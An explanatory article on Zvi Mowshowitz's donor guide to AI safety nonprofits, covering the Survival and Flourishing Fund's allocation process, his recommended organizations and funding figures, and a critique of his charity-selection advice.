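# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Big Nonprofits Post" as a donor guide to AI safety organizations

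## What is the Big Nonprofits Post, and where does its information come from?

"The Big Nonprofits Post" is a donor guide to charities, most of which work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz writes it for his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, which mostly covers AI developments. Anonymous donors support him so that he can write full time. He also heads Balsa Research, a small policy group whose first target is the Jones Act, which bars foreign ships from carrying goods between American ports.

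Mowshowitz published the guide in late November 2024 and again in late November 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *Giving Tuesday* that he did not have time for a 2026 edition. Before the first edition, he had no great places to suggest to people who asked how a donation might help AI go better. Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that this changed when he served that year as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Recommenders read applications from charities and direct a share of the fund's money, and most of the guide's content comes from that reading.

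The second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, combines Mowshowitz's findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) (Mowshowitz, 2025). Most of the organizations it lists applied to at least one of those rounds, but some applied to neither, so a charity's inclusion doesn't mean that SFF ever looked at it.

### The fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, supplies most of SFF's money and is the only funder named in the fund's 2024 and 2025 announcements. He set up SFF largely so that other people would make his donation decisions. Mowshowitz explains that this lets Tallinn credibly tell people the decisions are not his, and means he need not wonder whether everyone he talks to is trying to raise money. SFF organizes its rounds with Tallinn and a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has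 advised the fund as a volunteer.

The sums have grown a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list $2.01 million for the first round, at the end of 2019, and $9.609 million for the second round of 2021, which was Mowshowitz's first. The main 2024 round came to $19.86 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025, above the advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give to the same charity first. For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across a main round and three smaller ones on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

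### From too much money to too little

In 2021, Mowshowitz had trouble finding enough worthwhile applications to use up the budget. He wrote that any one of the round's six recommenders, given all the money, would have returned a substantial part of it. The group nearly spent it all, but only by pooling everything that at least one of them thought worthwhile. In practice, an application had to be better than funding nothing, and the main question after that was how much money the applicant could use. Most of the $9.6 million went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Mowshowitz does not consider himself a member and has deep disagreements with how it operates.

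Three years later he found "an embarrassment of riches". There were more than twice as many applications as in 2021, they were better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Part of the improvement came from a change in the fund's rules. By 2024 a charity normally had to win a small early grant before the recommenders would consider it, and Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, credits this filter with greatly raising the average quality of the applications he saw. The 2021 applications had not been filtered this way, so the two years are not directly comparable.

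In 2025 he saw still more good applications, many from organizations that were outgrowing what SFF could give. He served a fourth time in 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021.

### How the 2024 round worked

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In 2024 it ran roughly like this:

1. An organization fills out an application, which goes to a group of people called speculation granters.
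2. Any of them can give the applicant money right away. An application that collects at least $10,000 in these speculation grants goes forward to the main round. Recommenders may also consider one that does not, but they don't have to.
3. Twelve recommenders read the applications. Six sat on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track.
4. Each track holds three or four meetings of three hours. Before and between them the recommenders investigate, interview some applicants and compare notes.
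5. Each recommender enters a value curve for each charity, which states how much the next dollar (the marginal dollar) is worth after the charity has already received a given amount. Recommenders keep revising the curves as they learn more.
6. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender gets to allocate.
7. Software then cycles through the recommenders. At each turn a recommender's next $1,000 goes to whichever charity that person's curves rank highest, given everything the charity has received so far from anyone. This continues until the budgets run out.

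Tallinn can still make some final adjustments to the amounts.

Speculation grants exist partly because a full round takes months and some needs are urgent. As of February 2025, about 40 people could make them, with a combined budget of around $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Mowshowitz is one of them. The early grant is deducted from whatever the round later recommends, so a charity that has received $50,000 and then gets a recommendation of $80,000 receives another $30,000. If the recommendation is lower than the early grant, the charity keeps the difference. The largest such difference in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) was for a philosophy and AI lab at the Australian National University, which had $480,000 in speculation grants and a recommendation of $32,000.

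Granters have a reason to avoid results like that, because the recommenders' judgment of their grants determines how much they can give away next time. In the fund's own example, a granter with a $200,000 budget spends $50,000 on one institute. Recommenders later judge that grant to have been worth as much as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. If Tallinn has chosen to refill budgets at three times that value, the granter gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. When a granter is also a recommender, the software excludes that person's own opinion of the grant. Still, the arrangement rewards granters for guessing what recommenders will like, so the early filter and the main round are less independent than two separate evaluations of a charity would be.

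### A worked example

The consequences of the turn-taking in the last step are easier to see with small numbers. Suppose there are three charities and two recommenders, R1 and R2, with $3,000 each.

R1 values each dollar to A at 10 for the first $2,000 and at 1 after that, each dollar to B at 5, and each dollar to C at 0. R2 values each dollar to C at 8 for the first $1,000 and at 2 after that. R2 also values each dollar to A at 6 for the first $2,000 and at 0 after that, and each dollar to B at 4. R1 goes first.

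| Turn | Who gives | Value of the next dollar to A, B, C | $1,000 goes to | Totals so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | 10, 5, 0 | A | $1,000, $0, $0 |
| 2 | R2 | 6, 4, 8 | C | $1,000, $0, $1,000 |
| 3 | R1 | 10, 5, 0 | A | $2,000, $0, $1,000 |
| 4 | R2 | 0, 4, 2 | B | $2,000, $1,000, $1,000 |
| 5 | R1 | 1, 5, 0 | B | $2,000, $2,000, $1,000 |
| 6 | R2 | 0, 4, 2 | B | $2,000, $3,000, $1,000 |

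C gets its $1,000 even though R1 thinks it worthless, because it needs only one supporter. R2 initially prefers A to B but gives A nothing. By the time R2 would turn to A, R1 has already given A all the money R2 thinks it can use, so R2's remaining $2,000 goes to B.

Averaging would have given a different result. If one person spent the whole $6,000 according to the plain average of the two recommenders' values, A would again get $2,000. But the average value of C's first dollar is 4 and that of B's is 4.5, so B would get the remaining $4,000 and C nothing. SFF does run a similar calculation, called the synthetic mean recommender, alongside the human recommenders, but it allocates only a small part of the money ($1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025). The rest depends on how strongly individual recommenders favor each project. SFF has described this as its intention since at least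 its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), which says the process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them agree on. In the 2025 results, for instance, all $336,000 for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, came from the freedom track.

Mowshowitz described a drawback of this method after his first round. R1 values C at 0. If R1 thought C was dangerous, the table would look the same, because the allocation step hardly distinguishes "not that great" from "terrible". R1 could only try to talk R2 out of funding C. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see. Recommenders can also gain by holding back when they expect someone else to fund a popular charity. In the example, both recommenders liked A, but R1 paid for all of it, which freed R2's money for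 other things. Mowshowitz's impression in 2021 was that his colleagues reported what they really thought, which the method depends on.

### The freedom track

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added the fairness and freedom tracks in 2024. Some people worried that the usual process gave freedom too little weight, and the three people on Mowshowitz's track had instructions to give it more, especially where it relates to AI. In announcing the 2026 round, SFF describes the aim as avoiding concentrations of authority and supporting uses of AI that strengthen human freedom.

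It was not obvious how the freedom theme applied to any given application. Preventing AI from killing everyone would protect freedom, but the fund was already addressing that danger. It was also unclear whether helping the United States stay ahead of China counted, given how the Chinese Communist Party governs, or whether light regulation today counted if it prevented much heavier regulation later. Mowshowitz asked at the first meeting how much the theme should matter and learned that it should matter somewhat, without crowding out everything else. Few applications had a strong freedom argument. He read all the applications, moved the explicitly freedom-focused ones well up his ranking, and otherwise funded what seemed best to him. His main complaint was isolation, because he could compare notes with only two other people while evaluating well over 100 charities in far too little time.

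His influence on where the money went has probably grown since. In 2024, $3.29 million went through the freedom track, and Mowshowitz estimated that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. In 2025, the three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, more than the $2 million to $4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected. The six people on the main track directed $14.97 million. SFF does not break these totals down by person, but an even split would put each freedom recommender at about $4.7 million. Little of this money went to freedom as a separate cause. Applications that targeted freedom but not fairness received $1.11 million from all the recommenders together, and SFF says the division into tracks had become less meaningful.

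### Applicants who took his advice

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published a list of things an organization should do if it wanted money from SFF. He made clear that the list described what the process rewarded, not what he wished organizations would do. Asking for a lot of money, with a credible story about how to spend it, was near the top. The list also included being legible, meaning easy for an outside funder to understand and check. It also helped to have links to trusted insiders and no conspicuous risk of doing harm.

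The advice to ask for a lot came partly from how recommenders entered their values at the time. They set three things for each charity: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further dollars became useless, and how sharply the line between those two points curved. By default the line was straight, so if a charity could make good use of $100,000 and asked for exactly that, its 50,000th dollar was valued at half as much as its first. If the same charity asked for $500,000 and the recommender accepted that figure as the end point, the 50,000th dollar was valued at 90% of the first, and the 100,000th at 80%. The bigger request made the first $100,000 much easier to get. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected for far less than the whole effect.

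Mowshowitz found that many of the new applications in 2024 asked for far more than the organization had ever spent, and presented a clear story, credible connections and no visible downside. He attributed this to his own earlier post. That may be partly right, but he also reports that essentially every applicant was trying to grow that year, which would have led to large requests even if no one had read the post.

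He does not regret publishing the advice, but he had to adjust for it. He made a separate pass through the applications to judge whether each request was a reasonable size for the organization, and he tried to reward modest requests. He also considered whether a charity wanted SFF to fund all or only part of its budget, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the planned growth was faster than is usually wise.

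The software had since improved, and recommenders could now describe a charity's value in several straight segments, like R1's curve for A in the example, which is high up to $2,000 and low after that. They could easily say that a charity should get its first $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing beyond that, however much it had asked for. Mowshowitz guesses that asking for more still helps on average, though less than it used to, and he knows of at least one recommender with whom it backfired.

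## Which organizations does it recommend, and which did the fund pass over?

### How an entry works

For each organization in the guide, Mowshowitz gives its focus and its leader's name, rates how much funding it needs and how confident he is in it, and then comments in anything from one sentence to a page. He includes the leader's name partly as a safety check against confusing organizations with similar names. For example, the 2025 edition has separate entries for the Institute for Law and AI and the Institute for Law and AI Risk.

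"Funding needed" is his estimate of how much more money an organization could use. Low means less than about $250,000 would probably be enough, medium means between $250,000 and $2 million, and high means the organization could probably make good use of more than $2 million.

A high "confidence level" means that Mowshowitz knows enough to be confident the organization is at least a good pick, not that he expects its work to succeed. He gives high confidence to the Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), even though he thinks the work will probably amount to nothing. The possible benefit is large, the risk of harm seems small, and he is sure the people there can do the mathematics. A low rating is still praise, and often means only that he lacked time to investigate. The labels can also be out of date. In 2025, he wrote that he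 had moved the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how a pause in AI development could work, down to low confidence, but its label still reads medium.

The table counts the entries in each edition by category, with the number at high, medium and low confidence.

| Category | 2024 (high / medium / low) | 2025 (high / medium / low) |
|---|---|---|
| His own projects | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
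| Non-technical AI research and education | 8 / 1 / 1 | 8 / 2 / 2 |
| Pausing AI or an international treaty | (under policy) | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| AI policy and diplomacy | 7 / 7 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 6 |
| Machine learning alignment research | 6 / 2 / 3 | 7 / 2 / 1 |
| Other technical work | – | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Math, decision theory and agent foundations | 4 / 0 / 2 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Other projects | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
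| Biological risk | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Donation advisers | – | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Regranters | 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Talent funnels | 3 / 4 / 8 | 5 / 4 / 10 |
| **Total** | **33 / 20 / 21 (74 entries)** | **38 / 18 / 27 (83 entries)** |

Regranters take donations and pass them on as grants, and talent funnels recruit or train people for the field. The 83 entries in the 2025 post cover 82 organizations, because the Effective Institutions Project appears twice, once for its own work and once as an adviser to donors.

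The number of entries with a high funding need doubled, from 16 to 32. Mowshowitz noticed the increase but decided not to change the thresholds.

A reader of the 2025 edition objected in the comments that "Funding Needed: Low" is misleading, and the objection is correct. The scale measures the size of an organization's funding gap but not its urgency. A training program that costs $150,000 a year and will close next month without a donation would be rated low, while an organization with two years of money in the bank and a credible plan to spend another $3 million would be rated high. A donor skimming the list may conclude that only the second needs help. Something close to this happened in the first edition, where Mowshowitz rated the funding need of Roman Yampolskiy's cybersecurity lab at the University of Louisville as low, then wrote that if Yampolskiy was in danger of not being able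 to do a planned PhD, someone should obviously fix that. Donors who want to know about urgency have to read the comment or ask the organization.

### The main picks

Mowshowitz's top choice in 2025, across all categories, was Lightcone Infrastructure. It runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, the more technical Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. He thinks losing any of the three would be a serious and avoidable mistake. He estimates that Lightcone costs about $3 million a year to run, some of which the venue earns back, and believes it could use more than ten times that well, for instance by paying off its mortgage and buying neighboring buildings. He discloses long-standing ties to the people who run it.

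The AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop, and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Among the 2024 applications where Mowshowitz had no conflict of interest, this was the one he most wanted to fund. He would fund it partly in return for what its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has already done. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticize the company, and Mowshowitz credits him with winning other OpenAI employees the freedom to speak. By late 2025 the project had enough money for the medium term, so the post strongly endorses it but doesn't ask donors to fund it.

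METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests whether leading AI models have dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz considers it the gold standard for outside testing and thinks the AI companies should pay for all of it, but they don't. He especially recommends METR to donors outside the field who are giving large sums and need a choice that is easy to justify.

Mowshowitz recommends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) only to donors who share its view of the problem. MIRI concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and now mostly campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Mowshowitz doesn't fully agree with its approach, but he thinks MIRI has accomplished enough that someone should fund it to do whatever it thinks best.

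Three of the policy picks rest partly on things he has seen in private:

- The Center for AI Safety organized a widely signed statement on AI risk and helped advance SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Mowshowitz says that some of its other achievements are not public, and that policy would be a lot worse without it. Donors who care most about policy can give to its Action Fund, which can spend more on political activity than an ordinary charity can.
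- The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology policy group that can speak to Republicans in their own terms, which few others in the field can do. He has had strong disagreements with its AI specialists, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, and calls Ball perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047. He recommends FAI anyway, because there is no good alternative on the right and because he has private reasons to think it has been effective.
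- The Secure AI Project, new in 2025, advocates for AI companies to publish safety and security protocols. He has worked with its staff, and found them careful about detail and able to get results.

An outsider can check the statement and the history of the bill, but has to take the private evidence on trust.

Orthogonal, another of Mowshowitz's picks, works on agent foundations, which tries to solve the mathematics of how an intelligent agent should reason and choose, so that people could build an AI whose behavior they understand from the start. Most current AI development takes a different approach, and Mowshowitz calls Orthogonal a long shot. He also reports that his sources are less enthusiastic about it than they used to be. But he argues that only a handful of groups are attempting anything that would be enough if it worked, and that Orthogonal still looks like one of them. He has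 funded it himself.

### What changed between the editions

Mowshowitz added 15 entries and dropped six between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Of the organizations in both, his confidence labels rose for seven and fell for six.

METR's funding need changed the most. Mowshowitz rated it "None Whatsoever" in the first edition, because METR had just raised a large amount from other sources. A year later METR was raising money again, and he rated its need as high.

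Mowshowitz raised the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which writes policy research for government officials, from medium to high confidence. In 2024 he respected its leader, Peter Wildeford, but was less sure of its impact than of similar groups' impact. By 2025 Wildeford was publishing more work that he could read and use. Mowshowitz also raised the Alignment in Complex Systems research group, which studies interactions among many AI systems and people, from medium to high after it produced *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans could lose influence bit by bit.

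Safer AI, which works on safety specifications and European AI policy, went from high to low. Its founder, Simeon Campos, was stepping down as leader to start a company, and much of the original recommendation had been about Campos personally. SFF had already made its 2025 decisions when the news came. Mowshowitz advises donors to reassess the organization before giving it much.

Some of the other downgrades may have little to do with the organizations themselves. If Mowshowitz had last investigated a group in 2024 and had heard nothing since, he lowered his confidence somewhat because his information was old. But he had specific worries about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group that fell from medium to low. He mentions its size, its moderate policy requests, the change of government in Britain and doubts about how much Britain can influence other countries.

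Mowshowitz dropped two policy groups, the Center for AI Policy and Pause AI, from the guide without explanation. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards. He had given it a high confidence rating in 2024, largely for a model bill he thought very well written. Pause AI holds protests calling for a halt to AI development. He had rated it medium even though he did not think a pause was the best policy, because he likes people to stand up for what they believe.

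Mowshowitz gives several possible reasons for these removals. Some organizations asked him to leave them out. He also raised the bar for inclusion in 2025 because the post was already very long. In other cases, he may not know enough about a group or may fear that his knowledge is out of date. He also leaves out organizations that he considers a poor use of the next dollar, but he doesn't say which they are, so a removal alone doesn't show that he has a low opinion of a group.

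### Comparing the list with the fund's grants

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 89 organizations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025. Mowshowitz's guide for that year lists about 40 of them, including all eight that SFF recommended for more than $1 million each, though for the research institute RAND he recommends one particular project.

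The next table shows what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2024 and 2025 for the main picks above. The last two columns show how much of the 2025 figure came from Mowshowitz's freedom track and how much depended on matching donations.

| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | From the freedom track, 2025 | As a matching pledge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | $361,000 | $500,000 |
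| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | $1,561,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,311,000 | $26,000 | $500,000 |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $2,767,000 | $1,061,000 | $306,000 | $0 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 | $355,000 | $0 |
| METR | $204,000 | $548,000 | $265,000 | $428,000 |
| Secure AI Project | not listed | $383,000 | $331,000 | $0 |
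| Orthogonal | not listed | not listed | – | – |

The Secure AI Project received more than its figure, because it had already been given $520,000 in speculation grants and could keep the difference.

In 2024, SFF funded most of the organizations he was confident in. Setting aside his own blog, SFF itself and Emergent Ventures (a program of small grants to individuals, run by the economist Tyler Cowen), the first edition has 30 high-confidence entries, and 25 of those organizations appear among that year's grants. The five that don't are:

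- Orthogonal
- AI Safety Camp, where newcomers learn by working on a real project
- the Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and solar flares
- Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research group, now called CORAL
- Yampolskiy's lab

All five probably applied, because Emergent Ventures is the only entry that Mowshowitz marks as not having been part of the SFF round. The evidence is better for the lab, because SFF also calculates which charities would gain from a larger budget. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows the University of Louisville receiving $30,000 if the round had another $10 million, but nothing if it had another $5 million. Pause AI and Transluce, a research group building tools to understand and oversee AI, don't appear among the 2024 grants either. Mowshowitz noted that Transluce's plans were far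 bigger than SFF could have funded.

The fund sometimes recommends grants to organizations it previously passed over. In 2025, it recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, all from the freedom track, and $140,000 for CORAL.

The 2025 edition includes organizations that never applied, so it is harder to tell which ones the fund turned down. Fourteen of the high-confidence charities received no grant that year. Three of them do technical alignment research and had received money in 2024: the Alignment Research Center ($197,000), Apollo Research ($251,000) and Simplex ($74,000). They may have been turned down in 2025 or may not have applied.

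A few applicants received nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists two of them, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which would have received $360,000 from an extra $5 million, and Non-Trivial, a program for high school students, which would have received $20,000. Manifund, a regranter, was probably a third, since the charity that received its 2024 grant would have received $580,000. Mowshowitz has medium confidence in Manifund and low confidence in the other two. With an extra $15 million in the round, METR would have gained $1.21 million, more than any other organization on the list, which suggests that it was still well short of what the recommenders thought it could use.

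These lists can't always show whether SFF passed over an organization, because it publishes most, but not all, of its recommendations and leaves small amounts out of its list of further opportunities.

### Why he passed over some of his own picks

Mowshowitz did not allocate SFF money the same way he made recommendations to outside donors. In 2024, several good organizations wanted more money than any one recommender had to give. He moved up applicants he thought would struggle to find funding elsewhere, and moved down large grants to applicants legible enough to raise money from others. His best example is METR, which already had a reputation well beyond the usual AI safety funders and a budget that was quickly outgrowing SFF's. He reasoned the same way about MIRI, but still saw value in giving such groups small amounts as an endorsement.

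The 2024 grants fit that account. The freedom track gave METR $2,000 and MIRI $54,000. A year later it gave MIRI $1.56 million, mostly as a pledge to match other people's donations dollar for dollar. Mowshowitz's share of that is not public.

Mowshowitz ruled out regranters early, since he could send the money directly to organizations he liked. In 2024, the main track gave $90,000 to Manifund and $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes small grants to AI safety projects, while the freedom track gave nothing to either. He also marked down talent funnels because he expected other recommenders to favor them. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, received $639,000 from the main track in 2024 and nothing from the freedom track.

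The freedom track's choices are only a rough guide to Mowshowitz's own, though. In 2025 it directed about $1 million to Principles of Intelligence, a fellowship program for new alignment researchers. He has low confidence in this talent funnel, so much of the support may have come from his colleagues.

Mowshowitz has said that in hindsight he would have liked to give more to the Effective Institutions Project, which looks for points where it can influence important decisions about AI. He says he confirmed privately that it helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab. SFF recommended $378,000 for it in 2025, of which $20,000 had already arrived as a speculation grant. The other $358,000 was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for each dollar from other donors, so the project needed to raise about $1.43 million by the end of March 2026 to collect it all. SFF's software raised the scores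 of charities that accepted matching pledges, to account for the outside money they would bring in, and Mowshowitz adjusted his value curves to allow for this.

### The 2026 outlook

In July 2026, Mowshowitz still planned to publish a third edition soon. He had just finished an SFF round in which more than 200 applications passed the initial filter, too many for him to keep track of. He thought the opportunities were much better than before, and would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more money than was available in the round.

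The same post introduced Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors coordinate their giving using SFF's allocation method. It was announced by Oliver Habryka, who helps lead Lightcone Infrastructure. Charities, companies and individuals can apply for money, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year can join as a funder. Funders decide whose evaluations to follow, or pick organizations themselves. Evaluators can ignore applications outside the areas they know, which Mowshowitz hopes will avoid the overload he saw at SFF. He signed up as an evaluator for the first round, which was expected to give out about $20 million, with recommendations due around October 23. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, and the platform takes 3%.

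On December 1, Mowshowitz published a shorter outlook in place of the third edition. It opens with a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, his own policy group, whose funding need he had rated medium the year before. Balsa is asking for $650,000, which would pay for as much growth as it thinks realistic in a year, starting with an analyst who has a defense background. With $250,000, it could hire an editor and otherwise carry on mostly as it is.

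The letter argues that this is an unusually good time to work on the Jones Act. Since March 2026, a broad waiver has let foreign ships carry petroleum products between American ports. Balsa found that the American ships the law protects stayed in full use even as dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade. It takes this as a sign of how much shipping the law normally prevents. The waiver is due to expire in February 2027.

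The rest of the outlook is about his other philanthropic work and his top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons.

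## What reasons does he give for choosing, and do they hold up?

Mowshowitz opens both editions with general advice on choosing a charity, and adds more in his introductions to the talent funnels and regranters. His arguments are short, and some conflict with each other or with how he has given away money himself.

### Fund what you think works

Mowshowitz tells donors to decide for themselves which causes matter and which strategies are promising, and not to defer to anyone, including him. He says they should fund only organizations that they think bring about good changes effectively.

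He stresses this most in policy, where the argument is strongest. A charity that distributes food badly mostly wastes the money, but a policy group that does its job well can win a law the donor thinks is harmful. People who worry about AI disagree about which laws those are, so a recommendation from someone with different views may lead a donor to fund the wrong group. For example, a donor who gave to both the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation because of their high confidence ratings would be supporting people who took opposite sides on SB 1047.

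But to follow the rule, donors have to judge both whether a group's goal is good and whether its work is effective, and the second is hard even for Mowshowitz. He considers most think tanks largely a waste of money, even for people who believe in their cause. In diplomacy, he writes, useful work and mere talk can look the same for a long time. He relies on track records, contacts and private information, and most of his readers have less access to all three.

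Balsa's December 2026 fundraising letter, which Mowshowitz published on his blog, illustrates the difficulty. The letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Matthews calculates that the foundation would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early, by the standard its global health and wellbeing teams use. A donor who thinks a campaign adds only a 0.1% chance should pay $170,000 by the same standard. Economists can estimate what repeal would be worth, but the right donation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

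So the rule works better for goals than for facts. Donors can decide for themselves what they want to happen, but they still need other people's evidence about who is likely to achieve it. The 2025 edition moves in this direction by telling readers to listen to arguments and evidence and to compare notes with individuals they trust, though Mowshowitz still warns against leaving too many decisions to large institutions.

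Comparing notes also matters because, when donors act only on their own judgment, one can fund a risky project even if nine others have concluded that it would do harm. Mowshowitz saw this weakness in SFF's allocation method, and his advice to individual donors has it too.

### Give where you know something others don't

Mowshowitz thinks the best places to give are where the donor has local knowledge. Large funders look for legible opportunities and can afford the best of them, so an excellent, legible charity has probably already raised what it needs. If a legible charity is still short of money, informed funders may well have considered and rejected it. Because of this adverse selection, the charities that remain are worse, on average, than they look. Donors can avoid the problem if they know why nobody else has given, and the best reason is that nobody else has heard of the opportunity.

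A good example comes from Manifund, a regranter that gives individuals budgets for making grants. In 2023, one of those individuals, Joel Becker, learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether even to ask for a desk and access to AI models for his research. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do the research instead of applying for jobs. A funder that waits for applications would probably have missed him. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

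METR fits the argument badly. It is about as legible as an AI safety charity can be, but it was short of money again in 2025. Informed funders still supported it, and SFF's recommenders would have given it more with a bigger budget.

The adverse selection argument holds only when large funders have enough money for every good, legible opportunity. Mowshowitz says this was roughly true in 2021 but no longer true in 2024. Adverse selection is therefore a weaker reason to avoid well-known charities now, though it could become stronger again if a lot of new money arrives.

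A charity can also lack money for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone Infrastructure even though its own recommenders found it highly effective. A lawsuit from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also made fundraising hard for Lightcone. Lightcone also says it lost several funders because of political or institutional constraints on their giving. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. But if they are right, a donor can know exactly why others haven't given, and Lightcone is a good opportunity even though it is well known in its field.

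When Mowshowitz vouches for an obscure group, other donors can justify funding it more easily. This helps the group, but a reader who funds it on his recommendation is no longer using local knowledge. After that publicity, a group still short of money a year later may be one that his readers considered and passed over. Donors who want the full benefit of his argument have to look outside the guide, and he encourages them to, telling them they don't need his approval.

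Relying on local knowledge also introduces bias, because people mostly know about their friends and colleagues. In the 2024 SFF round, Mowshowitz was most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment. He admits that this favors insiders and says he tried to correct for it, but probably not enough. A donor whose friends all work at one AI company will have the same bias and no fellow recommenders to point it out.

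### Don't think only about the next dollar

Mowshowitz warns against asking only what a charity would do with one more dollar, because charities can respond to that question in bad ways.

Suppose a charity has a core program that does 10 units of good per dollar and a side program that does 2. Each program costs $1 million, and the charity has raised $1 million. A donor with another $1 million is also considering a second charity, where each dollar does 5 units of good. If the donor considers only how much good the next dollar would do, which charity the donor chooses depends on which program the first charity has already paid for.

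| Program the first charity pays for | Value of the next dollar there | Where the donor gives | Total good, in millions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2 | The second charity | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Side | 10 | The first charity | 2 + 10 = 12 |

In each row, the donor makes the best choice available at that point. But the first charity can run both programs only by putting its most valuable work at risk, and less good gets done overall.

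The donor could instead commit in advance to valuing the next dollar at 2, whatever order the charity chose. A charity that paid for the side program first would then lose its core program, so it would have no reason to try. Mowshowitz presumably has this sort of reasoning in mind when he tells donors to use decision theory, which means choosing a policy while considering how others will react to it. But if a charity neglects its core work through bad planning, the policy requires the donor to let that work go unfunded, and the total falls to 7.

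As described earlier, a reader complained that the guide doesn't show which charities need money urgently. Donors would find that information useful, but if they gave to the charities closest to closing, charities would have a reason to keep their reserves low.

Mowshowitz also wants donors to be relaxed about giving a good charity somewhat more than it needs, since this relieves the pressure to raise money. The example supports this less. The well-run charity's second million does 2 units of good per dollar, when the donor could get 5 elsewhere. Giving it is justified only if financial security makes the charity's staff much more productive, or if the donor thinks rewarding good management will improve how other charities behave.

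Donors can create a similar problem for each other. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she does best to leave the gap to him and spend her money elsewhere. Bob has the same incentive, so both gain by hiding their plans and waiting. Effective Altruism Concepts' *philanthropic coordination* describes how both donors can end up giving to their second choices, while nobody funds the charity they both like best. In his 2025 edition, Mowshowitz says donors who insist on giving only when a project would otherwise collapse are "defecting", the game theory term for taking advantage of people who cooperate.

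The best reply to him is that donors can solve much of this by coordinating, while still considering what the next dollar does. Ben Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours proposes giving to any charity that is among the best the community as a whole should fund. A large donor can also stop basing its giving on charities' funding gaps. Good Ventures, a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, used to base its giving partly on how much GiveWell's top charities still needed. According to a note added later to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the foundation has since 2016 set a budget that is not tied to those gaps.

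A large donor could instead pay only a share, so that smaller donors can't leave it the whole bill. Hoffman objects in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that this treats the other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong.

SFF's turn-taking also lets people who favor the same charity split its cost, and it depends on estimates of what the next dollar is worth. Mowshowitz himself sometimes came close to the behavior he criticizes when choosing charities there, as when he left METR and MIRI largely to other funders in 2024. But he had a limited budget, as does a reader with $5,000. So the warning applies best to donors large enough to influence how a charity plans, while small donors lose little by asking what their money would add.

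### Pay people for what they have already done

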